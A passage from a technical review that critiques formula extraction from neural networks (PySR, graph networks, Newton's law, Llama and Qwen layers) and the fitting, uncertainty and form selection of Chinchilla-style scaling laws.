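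Internò and colleagues also ran PySR on the probe's output and say that it recovered the inverse-square law. Their best formula is $0.1/r^2$ plus a sine whose argument they do not print, and neither mass appears in the part they show. At a distance of 5, the first term is only 0.004, so the sine determines the result unless it is very close to zero. They list two simpler formulas for the same probe, $1/(1/r+1.16)$ and $\sin(\sin(\sin(0.07r)+0.48))$. In the first, force always increases with distance, and in the second it increases out to about 22 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. A reader who did not already know Newton's law would have little reason to identify the $1/r^2$ term as the discovery.

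In their work on simulated gases, they trained networks to predict the next state of a gas, used a probe to read out its internal energy, and searched for a formula. For a turbulent layer of gas, PySR returned $1.48P$, where $P$ is pressure, close to the exact law of $1.5P$. The supernova case amounts to a negative control, because the networks had failed to learn the motion and no probe's correlation with the true energy exceeded about 0.2. PySR still returned a simple formula, $0.35-0.06/(P+0.2)$, so it could also return one for a network that follows no law of gravity.

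For a red supergiant star, the formula was $1.45P+0.42\rho v_r^2$, where $\rho$ is density and $v_r$ is the speed of the gas towards or away from the centre. Internò and colleagues validate the second term by noting that it has units of energy density. But they had set PySR to penalise inconsistent units heavily, so the term was almost certain to pass this check.

### Accurate networks with different insides

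Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to the way the orbit transformer represents positions. Each of the 7,000 bands has its own vector, which is random at the start of training, so neighbouring bands begin unrelated. In the trained network, the best linear readout of a band's position from its vector had an R² of only about 0.86, and points on a circular orbit turned into four blurred clouds.

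Liu and colleagues argue that a network without an accurate map of space cannot calculate distances, and so cannot calculate forces. This explanation is incomplete, because the same network predicted positions almost perfectly. It must have handled position accurately somewhere, perhaps in a nonlinear form or in later layers. Internò and colleagues could read the force from a late layer of their version, which suggests the same.

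To find out when a good map appears, Liu and colleagues trained small networks on sine waves and fitted a law of their own:

$$1-R^2\approx0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}.$$

Here $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ the number of bands. The formula explained 99.5% of the variation for 64 to 1,024 bands and roughly 6,000 to 100,000 tokens. When the experiment was extended to 7,000 bands and 100 million tokens, the improvement with more data slowed markedly. The formula does not include this slowdown. At that point it gives an almost perfect map, with $1-R^2$ equal to 0.00004. It also fails for small amounts of data. With 7,000 bands and 10,000 tokens, it gives a $1-R^2$ of 1.7, although the value for a least-squares readout cannot exceed 1.

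Their next experiment avoided the problem by giving networks the coordinates directly. They added noise to the inputs during training, which stopped small errors from building up when the network predicted many steps ahead. Then they varied the *context length*, the number of past positions the network can use:

| Context length | R² for reading out the force | R² for reading out the shape of the ellipse |
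|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given two positions can estimate where the planet is and how fast it is moving, but needs the acceleration to predict the next step, whereas a network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. The long-context networks made better predictions far ahead, so selecting for accuracy would have favoured the network with the less precise representation of force.

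These readouts are limited evidence for a law. All the simulated planets orbited a star of the same mass, so the experiment did not test whether the networks had learned how force depends on mass. Each kind of network also represented the other's quantities fairly well. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can only find quantities that someone thought to look for, and they did not extract a formula.

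Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, did extract formulas from networks of different designs that were about equally accurate. They used graph networks, which calculate a "message" for each pair of particles, add up the messages each particle receives, and calculate its acceleration from the total. Forces add up in the same way. If $\phi(e)$ is the force that the network calculates from a message $e$, it must therefore satisfy

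$$\phi(e_a+e_b)=\phi(e_a)+\phi(e_b),$$

which makes $\phi$ linear. In two dimensions, a message with two components can then only be a linear transformation of the force, and a search on the messages can find the force law. A message with 100 components has room for many other arrangements.

One study tested four force laws and ran PySR on two message components for each. By a lenient count, PySR found the right form in all eight cases for networks with two-component messages, but in only four for networks with 100 components. Yet the networks' prediction errors were similar. For an inverse-square force, the error was 25.25 with two components and 24.07 with 100. A network's accuracy therefore gives little indication of whether a search will find a law in it.

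Some of the correct formulas for inverse-square forces omitted the mass of the particle receiving the message. The network can pass accelerations just as well as forces, and the receiver's mass cancels out of its acceleration. No amount of data on the particles' motion could determine whether the messages should contain forces or accelerations.

### A law recovered with help

*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) describes a graph network that led to Newton's law of gravitation. The network was trained on 30 years of positions of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. Its design already contained two of Newton's laws of motion, so only the dependence of force on mass and distance was left to discover. One part of the network calculated a force for each pair of bodies, and the design made the forces on the two bodies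 equal and opposite. The network then added up the forces on each body and divided the total by a learned number that acted as the body's mass.

Lemos and colleagues ran PySR on the part of the network that calculated forces. Of more than 100 million expressions, the one with the highest score was

$$\vec F=-\frac{G M_1M_2}{r^3}\,\vec r,$$

which is Newton's law in vector form. They also used the leading candidates to simulate three years of orbits outside the training data, and this formula had the lowest error. When they replaced that part of the network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the average error in the masses fell from 9.1% to 1.6%.

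The data also helped. They came from a NASA database of positions calculated from equations of motion fitted to observations, so the orbits already followed Newton's law apart from very small corrections. Lemos and colleagues also supplied the distance $r$ as an input to the search, and trained the network on relative errors so that weak forces counted as much as strong ones. Vafa and colleagues instead gave their network tokens as inputs and fine-tuned it to minimise squared error.

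The formula predicted the orbits better than the network it came from. This makes it strong evidence about gravity but weaker evidence about the network, because it gained that accuracy by departing from the network's outputs. Tan and colleagues found a similar result with a network trained on the Lorenz system. Their formulas had about twice the network's error on the training trajectory, but much lower errors on average over 200 new ones. A researcher who wants to describe a network should measure the formula's error against the network's outputs, including on unusual inputs, and treat better predictions of the world as a separate result.

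### Formulas for parts of a language model

Language models have no known law to compare with, except on tasks such as arithmetic. Tan and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to add and multiply three-digit numbers, count the ones in a string of digits, and convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. They then ran PySR on its answers. The correct formula was on PySR's list for every task except counting, but the selection rule chose a longer one each time. For the product of $x_0$ and $x_1$, it chose

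$$x_1\left(x_0+\frac{1}{1.66-31.3\sin x_0}\right).$$

Tan and colleagues interpret the extra terms as systematic errors in the model's arithmetic, but it is hard to see why such errors would depend on the sine of a whole number. A fraction like this one becomes large whenever its denominator is close to zero, so it can match a few badly wrong answers without describing any general tendency. To support their interpretation, they would need to test whether the longer formula predicts the model's mistakes on new numbers better than the correct formula does, but they do not report such a test.

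The formula for temperature is even harder to accept. As printed, it converts 30 °C to about 32 °F instead of 86 °F, although Tan and colleagues say the model gets this task mostly right. One of its terms is $x/(x-51.87)$, which is about 400 at 52 °C and small at most other temperatures. Either the printed formula contains a mistake or the search fitted the formula to one or two strange answers from the model.

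Tan and colleagues' experiment on the MLP layers of a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, has much better controls. These layers process each token's internal vector separately. The vectors have 1,536 components, too many for PySR, so the team compressed each layer's inputs to 32 numbers and its outputs to eight, keeping the directions with the most variation. They fitted one formula to each of the eight outputs, then replaced the layer with the formulas and measured how far the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) rose from its original value of 10.79.

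| What replaces the layers | 1 layer | 4 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas on compressed data | 0.444 | 2.547 | 19.723 |
| The real layers on compressed data | 0.451 | 2.955 | 58.727 |
| Nothing | 0.565 | 3.815 | 40.816 |

Leaving a layer out shows how much a worthless formula would damage the model's predictions. When formulas replace a single layer, they avoid only about a fifth of that damage. They do about as well as the real layer working on the same compressed data, so almost all the remaining damage comes from the compression. The formulas may fairly describe the part of the layer that survives compression, but most of what the layer contributes to the model's predictions lies outside that part.

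The layers in the table were also the easiest to replace. Tan and colleagues ranked all 28 layers by how much replacing each one hurt performance on validation text, replaced the least damaging first, and measured the results on separate test text. Using separate text avoids the bias of choosing layers and measuring results on the same data, but the results do not apply to the other layers. In the model's second layer, compression alone raised perplexity by 4.8, and replacing the layer with formulas raised it by 1,982.

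## Scaling laws of fixed form: many fits, different forecasts

Tan and colleagues let a program search for formulas. Most researchers who fit scaling laws do no searching. They take the standard formula,

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

and estimate its five constants from their training runs. Since the data no longer choose the terms, most of the selection problems disappear. But the data may still fail to pin down the constants.

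The formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the DeepMind study behind Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They split the loss of a trained network into three parts:

- $E$ is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can fully predict text.
- $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss of the best possible network with $N$ parameters.
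- $B/D^{\beta}$ is the further loss from training for a limited number of steps on $D$ tokens.

The split is exact, but Hoffmann and colleagues had to assume that the last part depends on $D$ alone and that both parts follow power laws. Theory for simpler cases suggested exponents of about 0.5, but their fit gave 0.34 and 0.28.

The formula was meant for deciding how to spend a compute budget. Training takes about $6ND$ floating-point operations (FLOP), so on a fixed budget, a larger network must be trained on less data. The lowest loss for a given budget occurs where $\alpha A/N^{\alpha}=\beta B/D^{\beta}$, and the best $N$ grows as compute to the power $a=\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$.

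### The usual fitting recipe

Most later work follows the recipe of Hoffmann and colleagues:

1. For each run, calculate the residual $r$, the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the measured one.
2. Convert each residual to a Huber loss, which is $r^2/2$ up to a cut-off $\delta$ and $\delta(|r|-\delta/2)$ beyond it, and add these up.
3. Choose a grid of starting values for the five constants, 4,500 combinations in all.
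4. From each starting point, run a solver called L-BFGS, which moves downhill until it reaches a local minimum.
5. Keep the lowest minimum found.

With $\delta=0.001$, the Huber loss gives outliers less influence than least squares does. A run with a 2% error counts about twice as much as a run with a 1% error, compared with four times as much under least squares. Hoffmann and colleagues found that larger values of $\delta$ made the law fit the small runs too closely and predict large held-out runs poorly.

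### The Chinchilla replication

DeepMind did not publish its losses, so Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) recovered 245 runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure. They left out the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter and refitted the formula to the other 240. The last column below is calculated from each set of constants for the compute DeepMind used to train Chinchilla.

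| Constants | $E$ | $A$ | $\alpha$ | $B$ | $\beta$ | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 93 |
| Published, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 59 |
| Refitted (standard error) | 1.8172 (0.03) | 482 (125) | 0.3478 (0.02) | 2,085 (1,293) | 0.3658 (0.02) | 18 |

DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio consistent with two of its three methods of estimating the optimum. The third method, a fitted formula, gave a different ratio as published but is consistent with 20 after refitting.

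Rounding caused part of the problem. Changing $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data term by 13% at 100 billion tokens, which adds about 0.04 to the predicted loss. That is some 15 times the seed noise that the OpenEuroLLM team measured. The rest came from the solver. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed that they had averaged the Huber losses over the runs instead of adding them up. This made the objective hundreds of times smaller, so the solver stopped before it reached the minimum.

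The same mistake made DeepMind's error bars far too narrow. DeepMind reported an 80% interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent $a$, based on 100 refits to random samples of the data. These refits had also stopped early, close to where they started, so the interval mostly reflected how little the solver had moved. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a standard error of 0.018, which gives an interval about 0.05 wide, 50 times the width of DeepMind's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as DeepMind's would take $50^2=2{,}500$ times as many runs as the 240 they used, or 600,000, and DeepMind had a little over 400.

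The replication's own estimates are sensitive to the five runs it omitted. Including them raises $\beta$ from 0.366 to 0.452 and $B$ from 2,085 to 12,530 (standard error 61,650). Besiroglu and colleagues report a best ratio of 25.6 tokens per parameter for this fit, but the constants they print for it give about 6 at Chinchilla's compute, so either the constants or the ratio must be wrong.

### Why the constants trade off

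The constants are hard to estimate because a change in one can make up for a change in another. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) fits the standard formula separately for five optimisers, the algorithms that update a network's weights during training, using networks of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The ± figures are the standard deviations of the constants when each law is refitted with one run left out at a time. The last column, $E+A/N^{\alpha}$ for a network of 270 million parameters, is calculated from the other three.

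| Optimiser | $A$ | $\alpha$ | $E$ | Predicted loss with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scion | 449 ± 541 | 0.34 ± 0.03 | 1.80 ± 0.11 | 2.41 |
| Muon | 1,148 ± 133 | 0.40 ± 0.01 | 1.90 ± 0.01 | 2.38 |
| SOAP | 2,175 ± 4,723 | 0.44 ± 0.05 | 2.00 ± 0.23 | 2.42 |
| Shampoo | 3,580 ± 4,024 | 0.46 ± 0.05 | 2.00 ± 0.07 | 2.47 |
| AdamW | 4,966 ± 4,612 | 0.49 ± 0.03 | 2.11 ± 0.03 | 2.47 |

$A$ varies elevenfold between optimisers, but the predicted loss varies by only 4%. Optimisers with a larger $A$ also have a larger $\alpha$ and a higher floor $E$. Raising $\alpha$ by 0.05 and multiplying $A$ by 2.6 leaves the size term unchanged at 270 million parameters and changes it by at most 9% across the range of the data. A small change in $E$ can offset part of that difference. Volkova and colleagues conclude that comparing optimisers by their fitted exponents is unreliable.

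Their ± figures also understate the uncertainty, because leaving out one run barely changes the data. Multiplying such a spread by √(n − 1), where n is the number of runs, converts it to a standard error. With 20 runs, ±0.03 would become a standard error of 0.13.

The floor has a particularly strong effect on the exponents. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) warns that leaving it out can more than halve a fitted exponent. The effect can be even larger. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, $\alpha$ is 0.348, but for a network with a billion parameters and unlimited data, the slope of log loss against log size is only 0.057, because most of the loss is the floor.

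Volkova and colleagues avoid the trade-off by fitting all five constants for AdamW only. For every other optimiser, they keep those constants and fit two multipliers, one for $N$ and one for $D$. They fitted both these shared-constant laws and separate laws for each optimiser to networks below a billion parameters, then predicted the losses at 1.5 billion. Sharing the constants cut the prediction error by more than half, even though the reported errors on the runs used for fitting were 3 to 27 times those of the separate laws.

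### Equally good fits, different forecasts

The *near-optimal set* contains every choice of constants that fits almost as well as the best one. When these choices give different predictions for new cases, statisticians call it the *Rashomon effect*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for this effect in four sets of runs: 149 from Apple, 81 from Marin, 123 from the Chinchilla figures and 133 from Meta's report on Llama 3.

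They fitted each set with the usual recipe and 3,125 starting points. The 14- to 146-fold differences in compute mentioned earlier are the ratios of the highest to the lowest forecast among constants that fitted at least as well.

These factors are so large partly because loss falls slowly with compute. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, at Chinchilla's scale, 14 times the compute lowers the loss by 3% and 146 times lowers it by about 5%. The forecasts may therefore be good enough for predicting the loss, but they are much less useful for deciding how much compute to buy.

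Part of the disagreement comes from poor fitting. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that the Huber loss of each standard fit was 2% to 180% above the lowest that any constants could achieve. The alternatives only had to match the standard fit's loss, so more of them qualified when that fit was poor. Using more starting points usually improved the fit, but for the Llama 3 runs, 32 starting points gave a better fit than 3,125.

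The solver may have stopped too early here as well. Averaging the loss over runs made DeepMind's fit stop early, and Mlodozeniec and Frei also define their loss as an average and used the solver's default settings. If their code follows their formula, a stricter stopping rule might remove some of the excess.

They also constructed an example in which two good fits give very different forecasts. They generated ten losses with 2% noise, at compute values from $10^{17}$ to $10^{21}$ FLOP, and fitted $E+A/C^{\alpha}$, where $C$ is compute. Two fits had Huber losses within 0.12% of each other and within 1% of the minimum. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest compute value, these fits differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

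They designed the example to be ambiguous, so we cannot infer from it how common such cases are. They also do not discuss that all the fits within 1% of the minimum predict a loss between 0.120 and 0.239 at $3\times10^{23}$ FLOP, while the curve that generated the data gives 0.045 there. That curve joins two power laws and has no floor. The fitted formula can only approximate the bend between them by adding a floor, so all the good fits level off too early. The range of their forecasts measures disagreement within one form, and it can exclude the true value if that form is wrong.

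Real forecasts can also be much worse than the fit suggests. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the standard formula had an average Huber loss of $0.8\times10^{-5}$ on the runs used for fitting and 9.0 to $9.8\times10^{-5}$ on held-out runs, with a compute gap of up to 1,024-fold. With the usual definition of the Huber loss, these are average errors of about 0.9% and 9–10%. These results come from the solver and training data that worked best for the formula.

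### Checking every possible fit

To prove that no better fit exists, Mlodozeniec and Frei had to rule out whole regions of constants at once. They first rewrote the formula as

$$L=E+C_1r_1^{s_1}+C_2r_2^{s_2},\qquad s_1=\ln\frac{N}{N_{\min}},\quad C_1=\frac{A}{N_{\min}^{\alpha}},\quad r_1=e^{-\alpha},$$

with the same substitutions for $D$ in the last term. $C_1$ is the size term for the smallest network in the data, and $r_1$ is the factor by which this term shrinks each time $N$ grows 2.72-fold. Raising any of the five new constants never lowers the prediction for any run.

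A box is a range of values for each constant. The prediction for every run is lowest when all the constants are at their lowest values and highest when they are all at their highest. For example, a box for a law with one input might allow $E$ from 1 to 1.5, $C$ from 1 to 1.5 and $r$ from 0.7 to 0.8. For the smallest network, where $s=0$, the predictions lie between 2 and 3. If the measured loss is 3.5, every law in the box predicts at least 0.5 too low, which gives a Huber loss of at least 0.00015 on that run. Averaging these minimum Huber losses over all runs gives a lower bound on the average Huber loss of any law in the box.

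The search, a *branch and bound* method, then works as follows:

1. Start with one box that contains all the constants under consideration.
2. Calculate the box's lower bound, and try its two extreme corners as candidate fits.
3. Discard any box whose lower bound is above the loss of the best fit found so far.
4. Split the remaining box with the smallest lower bound in half along its widest side, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for both halves.
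5. Stop when the best fit is within a chosen tolerance of the smallest remaining lower bound.

A similar search finds the highest forecast from any near-optimal fit at a given scale. It repeatedly splits the box that allows the highest forecast, discards boxes that cannot contain a near-optimal fit, and stops when every fit in the box with the highest possible forecast is near-optimal. The search for the lowest forecast works the same way. The highest and lowest forecasts at each scale form a *prediction envelope*, which contains the forecasts of every near-optimal fit inside the starting box.

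For the three-constant law in the constructed example, each limit took at most 45 seconds to compute. With five constants and the tolerances needed for real data, the search was too slow, so the factors of 14 to 146 come from ordinary local searches with 20 starting points. Those searches may have missed more extreme fits, so the true factors are at least this large.

### Bootstrap intervals and envelopes

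A bootstrap interval measures how much the best fit varies with the set of runs, while an envelope measures how much near-optimal fits to the same runs differ. Mlodozeniec and Frei's envelopes do not account for seed noise, and they have no set probability of containing the true value because the 1% tolerance is a free choice.

Standard statistics offers a way to choose the tolerance. When least squares is used to fit $p$ constants to $n$ runs with normal noise, a 95% interval for one prediction contains roughly the predictions of every fit whose squared error exceeds the minimum by at most a fraction $t^2/(n-p)$. Here $t$ is the usual multiplier for a 95% interval, about 2 in large samples. The fraction is 80% for ten runs and three constants, and 3.3% for 123 runs and five constants. The Huber loss would change these figures somewhat, but a 1% tolerance looks too strict in both cases, so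 the envelope in the constructed example is probably narrower than a 95% interval. By the same criterion, noise could account for a standard fit that exceeds the minimum by 2% but not for one that exceeds it by 180%.

A bootstrap's results also depend on the solver. Besiroglu and colleagues skipped the grid of starting points when they refitted the formula to 4,000 resamples, because a different solver came very close to the minimum without it. This saves a lot of time, but refits that all start from the same place may miss any distant set of constants that fits almost as well, which an envelope would include.

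When researchers fit one variable at a time, an interval can also cover either the uncertainty within one curve or the spread between curves. Barkeshli and colleagues fit loss against $N$ separately for each amount of data, and against $D$ separately for each model size, so every curve has its own floor and exponent. They give each exponent a bootstrap interval, corrected for bias and skew, and report the spread between curves separately. For networks trained on random walks, the size exponent averaged 1.03, with a standard deviation of 0.13 between curves. They note that this standard deviation leaves out the uncertainty within each curve.

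### Choices that papers leave out

Readers often cannot check a published fit. Of the 51 papers surveyed by Li and colleagues, 45 gave a scaling law with numbers, but only 28 described how they fitted the curve. Analysis code was provided by 19, and scores or saved networks by 17. Fifteen did not explain how they counted parameters or compute, and most reported no meaningful test of their law.

Li and colleagues then refitted the formula to three sets of runs, changing one choice at a time:

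- **Starting point.** On the recovered Chinchilla data, a solver that started from DeepMind's published constants returned almost the same constants. The full grid found a better fit elsewhere.
- **Range of data.** With only runs below 18 tokens per parameter, the best ratio at large compute came out below 18. With only runs above 22, it came out above 22.
- **Learning rate.** Using one learning rate for every size, instead of tuning it, changed the law dramatically.
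- **Counting parameters.** In one set of runs, leaving out embedding parameters gave a substantially different law, and the gap widened with scale.

The result for the range of data is the most worrying, because people usually fit a scaling law to find the best ratio. A team that expects a ratio of 30 and trains models only near that ratio may just confirm its expectation.

Even a well-documented fit can involve choices that its error bars don't reflect. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) tried values of $\delta$ from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-6}$ and kept the one with the best $R^2$. It also dropped the runs with the least data, because their losses were still falling when training ended and including them made the fit unstable. Both decisions are reasonable and openly reported, but a bootstrap that resampled only the remaining runs, with $\delta$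 already chosen, would leave out the uncertainty from both.

### Claims that survive

Some conclusions are much more robust than the constants they are based on. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that DeepMind's parameter counts differed by up to 15.2% from those implied by its descriptions of the networks. When they refitted the law with three versions of the counts, none of the five constants changed significantly, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter.

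They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying every count by the same number changed $A$ but hardly affected $\alpha$. The best ratio shifted to a new level and stayed constant as compute grew. Adding up to 40 million parameters to every count, or subtracting up to that many, had a larger effect because it changes small counts proportionally more than large ones. The fitted $\alpha$ then ranged from 0.20 to 0.48, and the best ratio began to rise or fall with compute. A ratio of about 20 within the range of the data is therefore a safer claim than any claim about how the ratio changes at larger scales.

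Comparisons between optimisers can also hold when the exponents are unreliable. Volkova and colleagues estimated that Muon uses data 2.08 times as efficiently as AdamW in one family of networks and 1.41 times in another, each with an error of ±0.08. The estimates differ by much more than these errors, which exclude uncertainty in the shared constants. Muon, Scion and SOAP were all clearly more data-efficient than AdamW in both families, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

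The best ratio of training tokens to parameters is quite uncertain for the largest compute budgets. Besiroglu and colleagues find that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter is consistent with their fit at $10^{26}$ FLOP, so the best network could have anywhere from 650 billion to 2 trillion parameters. If their refitted law is right, though, the loss hardly changes over this range. Training at 4 tokens per parameter would raise it by about 0.002 above the optimum, which is less than the seed noise in the OpenEuroLLM runs. Making up the difference would take about 19% more compute. Because the loss is nearly flat around the optimum, the best ratio is hard to estimate, but a moderate error in it raises the loss only slightly.

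## Choosing the form of a scaling law

The error bars and envelopes of the previous section take the standard formula as given. Researchers who are unsure of the formula have a further problem, because quite different formulas can fit the same runs equally well. Suppose a loss $L$ falls as some quantity $x$ grows, such as the number of training tokens in billions. Law 1 is a power law with a floor:

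$$L=1.5+2.5\,x^{-0.2}.$$

Law 2 is a quadratic in $s=\log_{10}x$ and has no floor:

$$\ln L=1.3863-0.2885\,s+0.02626\,s^2.$$

| $x$ | Law 1 | Law 2 | Gap, in units of seed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0000 | 4.0000 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 3.0774 | 3.0773 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 2.4953 | 2.4951 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 2.128 | 2.132 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.896 | 1.920 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.658 | 1.823 | 61 |

The last column uses the standard deviation of 0.0027 that the OpenEuroLLM team measured between seeds. From $x=1$ to 100, the laws differ by at most 0.01%, about an eighth of that standard deviation. At $x=1{,}000{,}000$, they differ by 10%. Law 2 also predicts that the loss rises once $x$ passes about 310,000, but no measurement below $x=100$ is evidence against it.

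Suppose a researcher trains 40 networks, at values of $x$ spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100, and picks the law that fits better. They will pick the right one only about 59% of the time, even if they know the constants of both laws beforehand. To be right 95% of the time, they would need about 2,000 networks in that range, or a single network at $x=10{,}000$.

### The usual candidates

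Most scaling laws belong to one of four families.

| Family | Formula | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | $Ax^{-\alpha}$ | A straight line when both axes are logarithmic |
| Power law with a floor | $E+Ax^{-\alpha}$ | Levels off at $E$ |
| Broken power law | $A\left(\frac{x_c}{x}\right)^{\alpha_2}\left(1+\frac{x_c}{x}\right)^{\alpha_1-\alpha_2}$ | Exponent $\alpha_1$ well below $x_c$ and $\alpha_2$ well above it |
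| Coupled form | $E+\left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^k$ | The benefit of more data depends on the size of the network |

Some of these contain others. Setting $E=0$ turns the second into the first, and setting $k=1$ turns the last into the standard formula.

*A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) goes through the common forms and warns that a fitted floor is not a measurement of the true floor. For example, someone who fitted Law 1 to data from Law 2 would report a floor of about 1.5 with a small error bar, although Law 2 has no floor.

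### Four formulas and seven points

Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026), in *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, chose among such forms with only seven points per curve. They trained three networks to predict how metals respond to light. Two were versions of a network that works with pairs of atoms, and the third also works with triples. They trained each network on seven training sets of 2,500 to 160,000 materials, averaging each loss over three random initialisations. They then fixed the training set at 20,000 materials and trained each network at seven parameter counts, which gave six curves in all.

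To each curve they fitted a pure power law, a power law with a floor, and two broken power laws, one with the amplitude $A$ fixed at 1 and one with $A$ free. They kept the form with the lowest AICc, the Akaike criterion for small samples. With $n=7$ points, its correction of $2k(k+1)/(n-k-1)$ is 3, 8 and 20 for $k=2$, 3 and 4 constants. The ordinary penalty of $2k$ raises the totals to 7, 14 and 28. A fourth constant therefore has to cut the mean squared error to about a seventh to pay for itself. These are the scores for the first network as the training set grows:

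| Form | Constants | AICc | Without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 2 | −36.20 | −39.20 |
| Power law with a floor | 3 | −29.20 | −37.20 |
| Broken power law, $A=1$ | 3 | **−57.74** | −65.74 |
| Broken power law, $A$ free | 4 | −49.89 | **−69.89** |

The correction changes which form is selected for each of the six curves. Without it, the four-constant form has the lowest score on all six.

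The evidence that the curve bends is much stronger. Calculated from the scores, the average error across the seven losses is about 0.046 for the pure power law and about 0.006 for the broken law with $A=1$, which has one more constant. In the selected fits, the exponent is 0.15–0.18 for small training sets and 0.38–0.42 for large ones.

The location of the bend, however, depends on the units of the loss. Fixing $A$ at 1 forces the loss at $x_c$ to equal $2^{\alpha_1-\alpha_2}$, which is 0.83 for the first network. Großmann and colleagues define the loss as the sum of two errors. If they had averaged the two instead, every loss would be half as large, and by their own fit even the smallest training set would give a loss below 0.83. The selected form could then no longer place the bend where it appears in the data. The form with $A$ free does not depend on units in this way, but the penalty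 kept it from being selected.

The scores also depend on which constants are counted. Statisticians normally include the noise level, because it is also estimated from the data, and this changes the total penalties to 14, 28 and 70. Most of the selections stay the same. But for the network that uses triples of atoms, the parameter curve with a floor scores 6.8 better than the pure power law if the noise level is left out, and 0.2 worse if it is included.

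Großmann and colleagues overrode the criterion on one of the six curves. A broken law scored better (−56.10) than the floored law (−54.73), but they kept the floored law so that all three networks would have the same form. They attribute the broken law's better score to the flexibility of a free amplitude. According to their table, however, the broken law with that score was the version without a free amplitude, which has as many constants as the floored law.

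Varying data and parameters together gave a clearer answer. For one network, a coupled form scored −344.50 on the full grid and an additive form scored −253.68. For another, the scores were −359.55 and −285.21 respectively. Both forms have five constants, so they incur the same penalty. The fits no longer needed a floor, because the shortage of data already explained why larger networks stopped improving. The floor in the one-variable fits reflected training on 20,000 materials, not a limit on what the networks could learn.

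### What a data set can resolve

It is possible to work out before fitting whether a data set could separate two exponents at all. Kirkley (2026), in *Detectability limits of scaling laws*, did this for systems that change size over time, such as growing cities. Each system's output is a power of its size, with an exponent $\beta$ that all systems share and a multiplier of its own. The smallest difference in exponent that any method can detect is

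$$\delta\beta_{\min}=\frac{z}{\sqrt S},$$

where $z$ is the number of standard errors the researcher asks for. $S$ measures how much each system's own size varies in the data. If deviations from the law are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, then $S$ is the sum of squared differences between each log size and that system's average, divided by $\sigma^2$. Deviations that persist for a long time usually make $S$ smaller.

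A system measured at only one size adds nothing to $S$, because any exponent can fit its output with a suitable multiplier. So we cannot distinguish two exponents by measuring many systems at one size each, unless we assume that the multipliers are unrelated to size.

Kirkley studied 381 American metropolitan areas from 1969 to 2019, and the metabolic rates of mammals, but no neural networks. Theories of city income predict exponents about 0.05 apart. Telling these theories apart takes roughly two decades of data with the best possible method and nearly four decades with the usual one. Treating the yearly deviations as independent would overstate the precision sixfold over the full period. Comparing cities with each other gives an exponent of 1.071 ± 0.018, but following each city over time gives 1.013 ± 0.040, which is consistent with proportionality.

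The nearest equivalent for networks is a comparison of models from different laboratories. Each training recipe has its own multiplier, so a laboratory's results help determine the form of the law only if they include several model sizes trained with the same recipe. Poor tuning that affects neighbouring sizes similarly would have the same effect as a city's persistent deviations.

The same kind of calculation works for Law 1. With seven runs spaced evenly from $x=1$ to 100 and the OpenEuroLLM seed noise, a researcher could separate exponents about 0.001 apart if the floor were known. If the floor had to be fitted too, the exponents would have to be about 0.006 apart, which is about 3% of Law 1's exponent of 0.2. Yet even with 40 runs, a researcher cannot tell Law 1 from Law 2, which has no exponent. Kirkley's limit assumes that the law is a power law and gives the precision with which one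 can measure its exponent.

Any such calculation needs an estimate of the noise. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* used one seed per configuration in its tuning sweeps and acknowledges that this does not estimate the variation between initialisations. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell whether the difference in fit between two forms is larger than the noise.

### Tests on larger runs

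Researchers more often choose between forms by predicting runs that they left out of the fit. How much they learn depends on how far those runs are from the fitted ones. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) refitted several published formulas to its own runs, and its proposed form predicted best, both for runs left out one at a time and for runs that used more compute than those in the fit. It also shows three extra runs with twice the largest compute in the fit, which is a small extrapolation. Laws 1 and 2 differ by 0.0003 at $x=200$, a tenth of the seed noise, and by 0.008 at $x=2{,}000$, about three times the noise.

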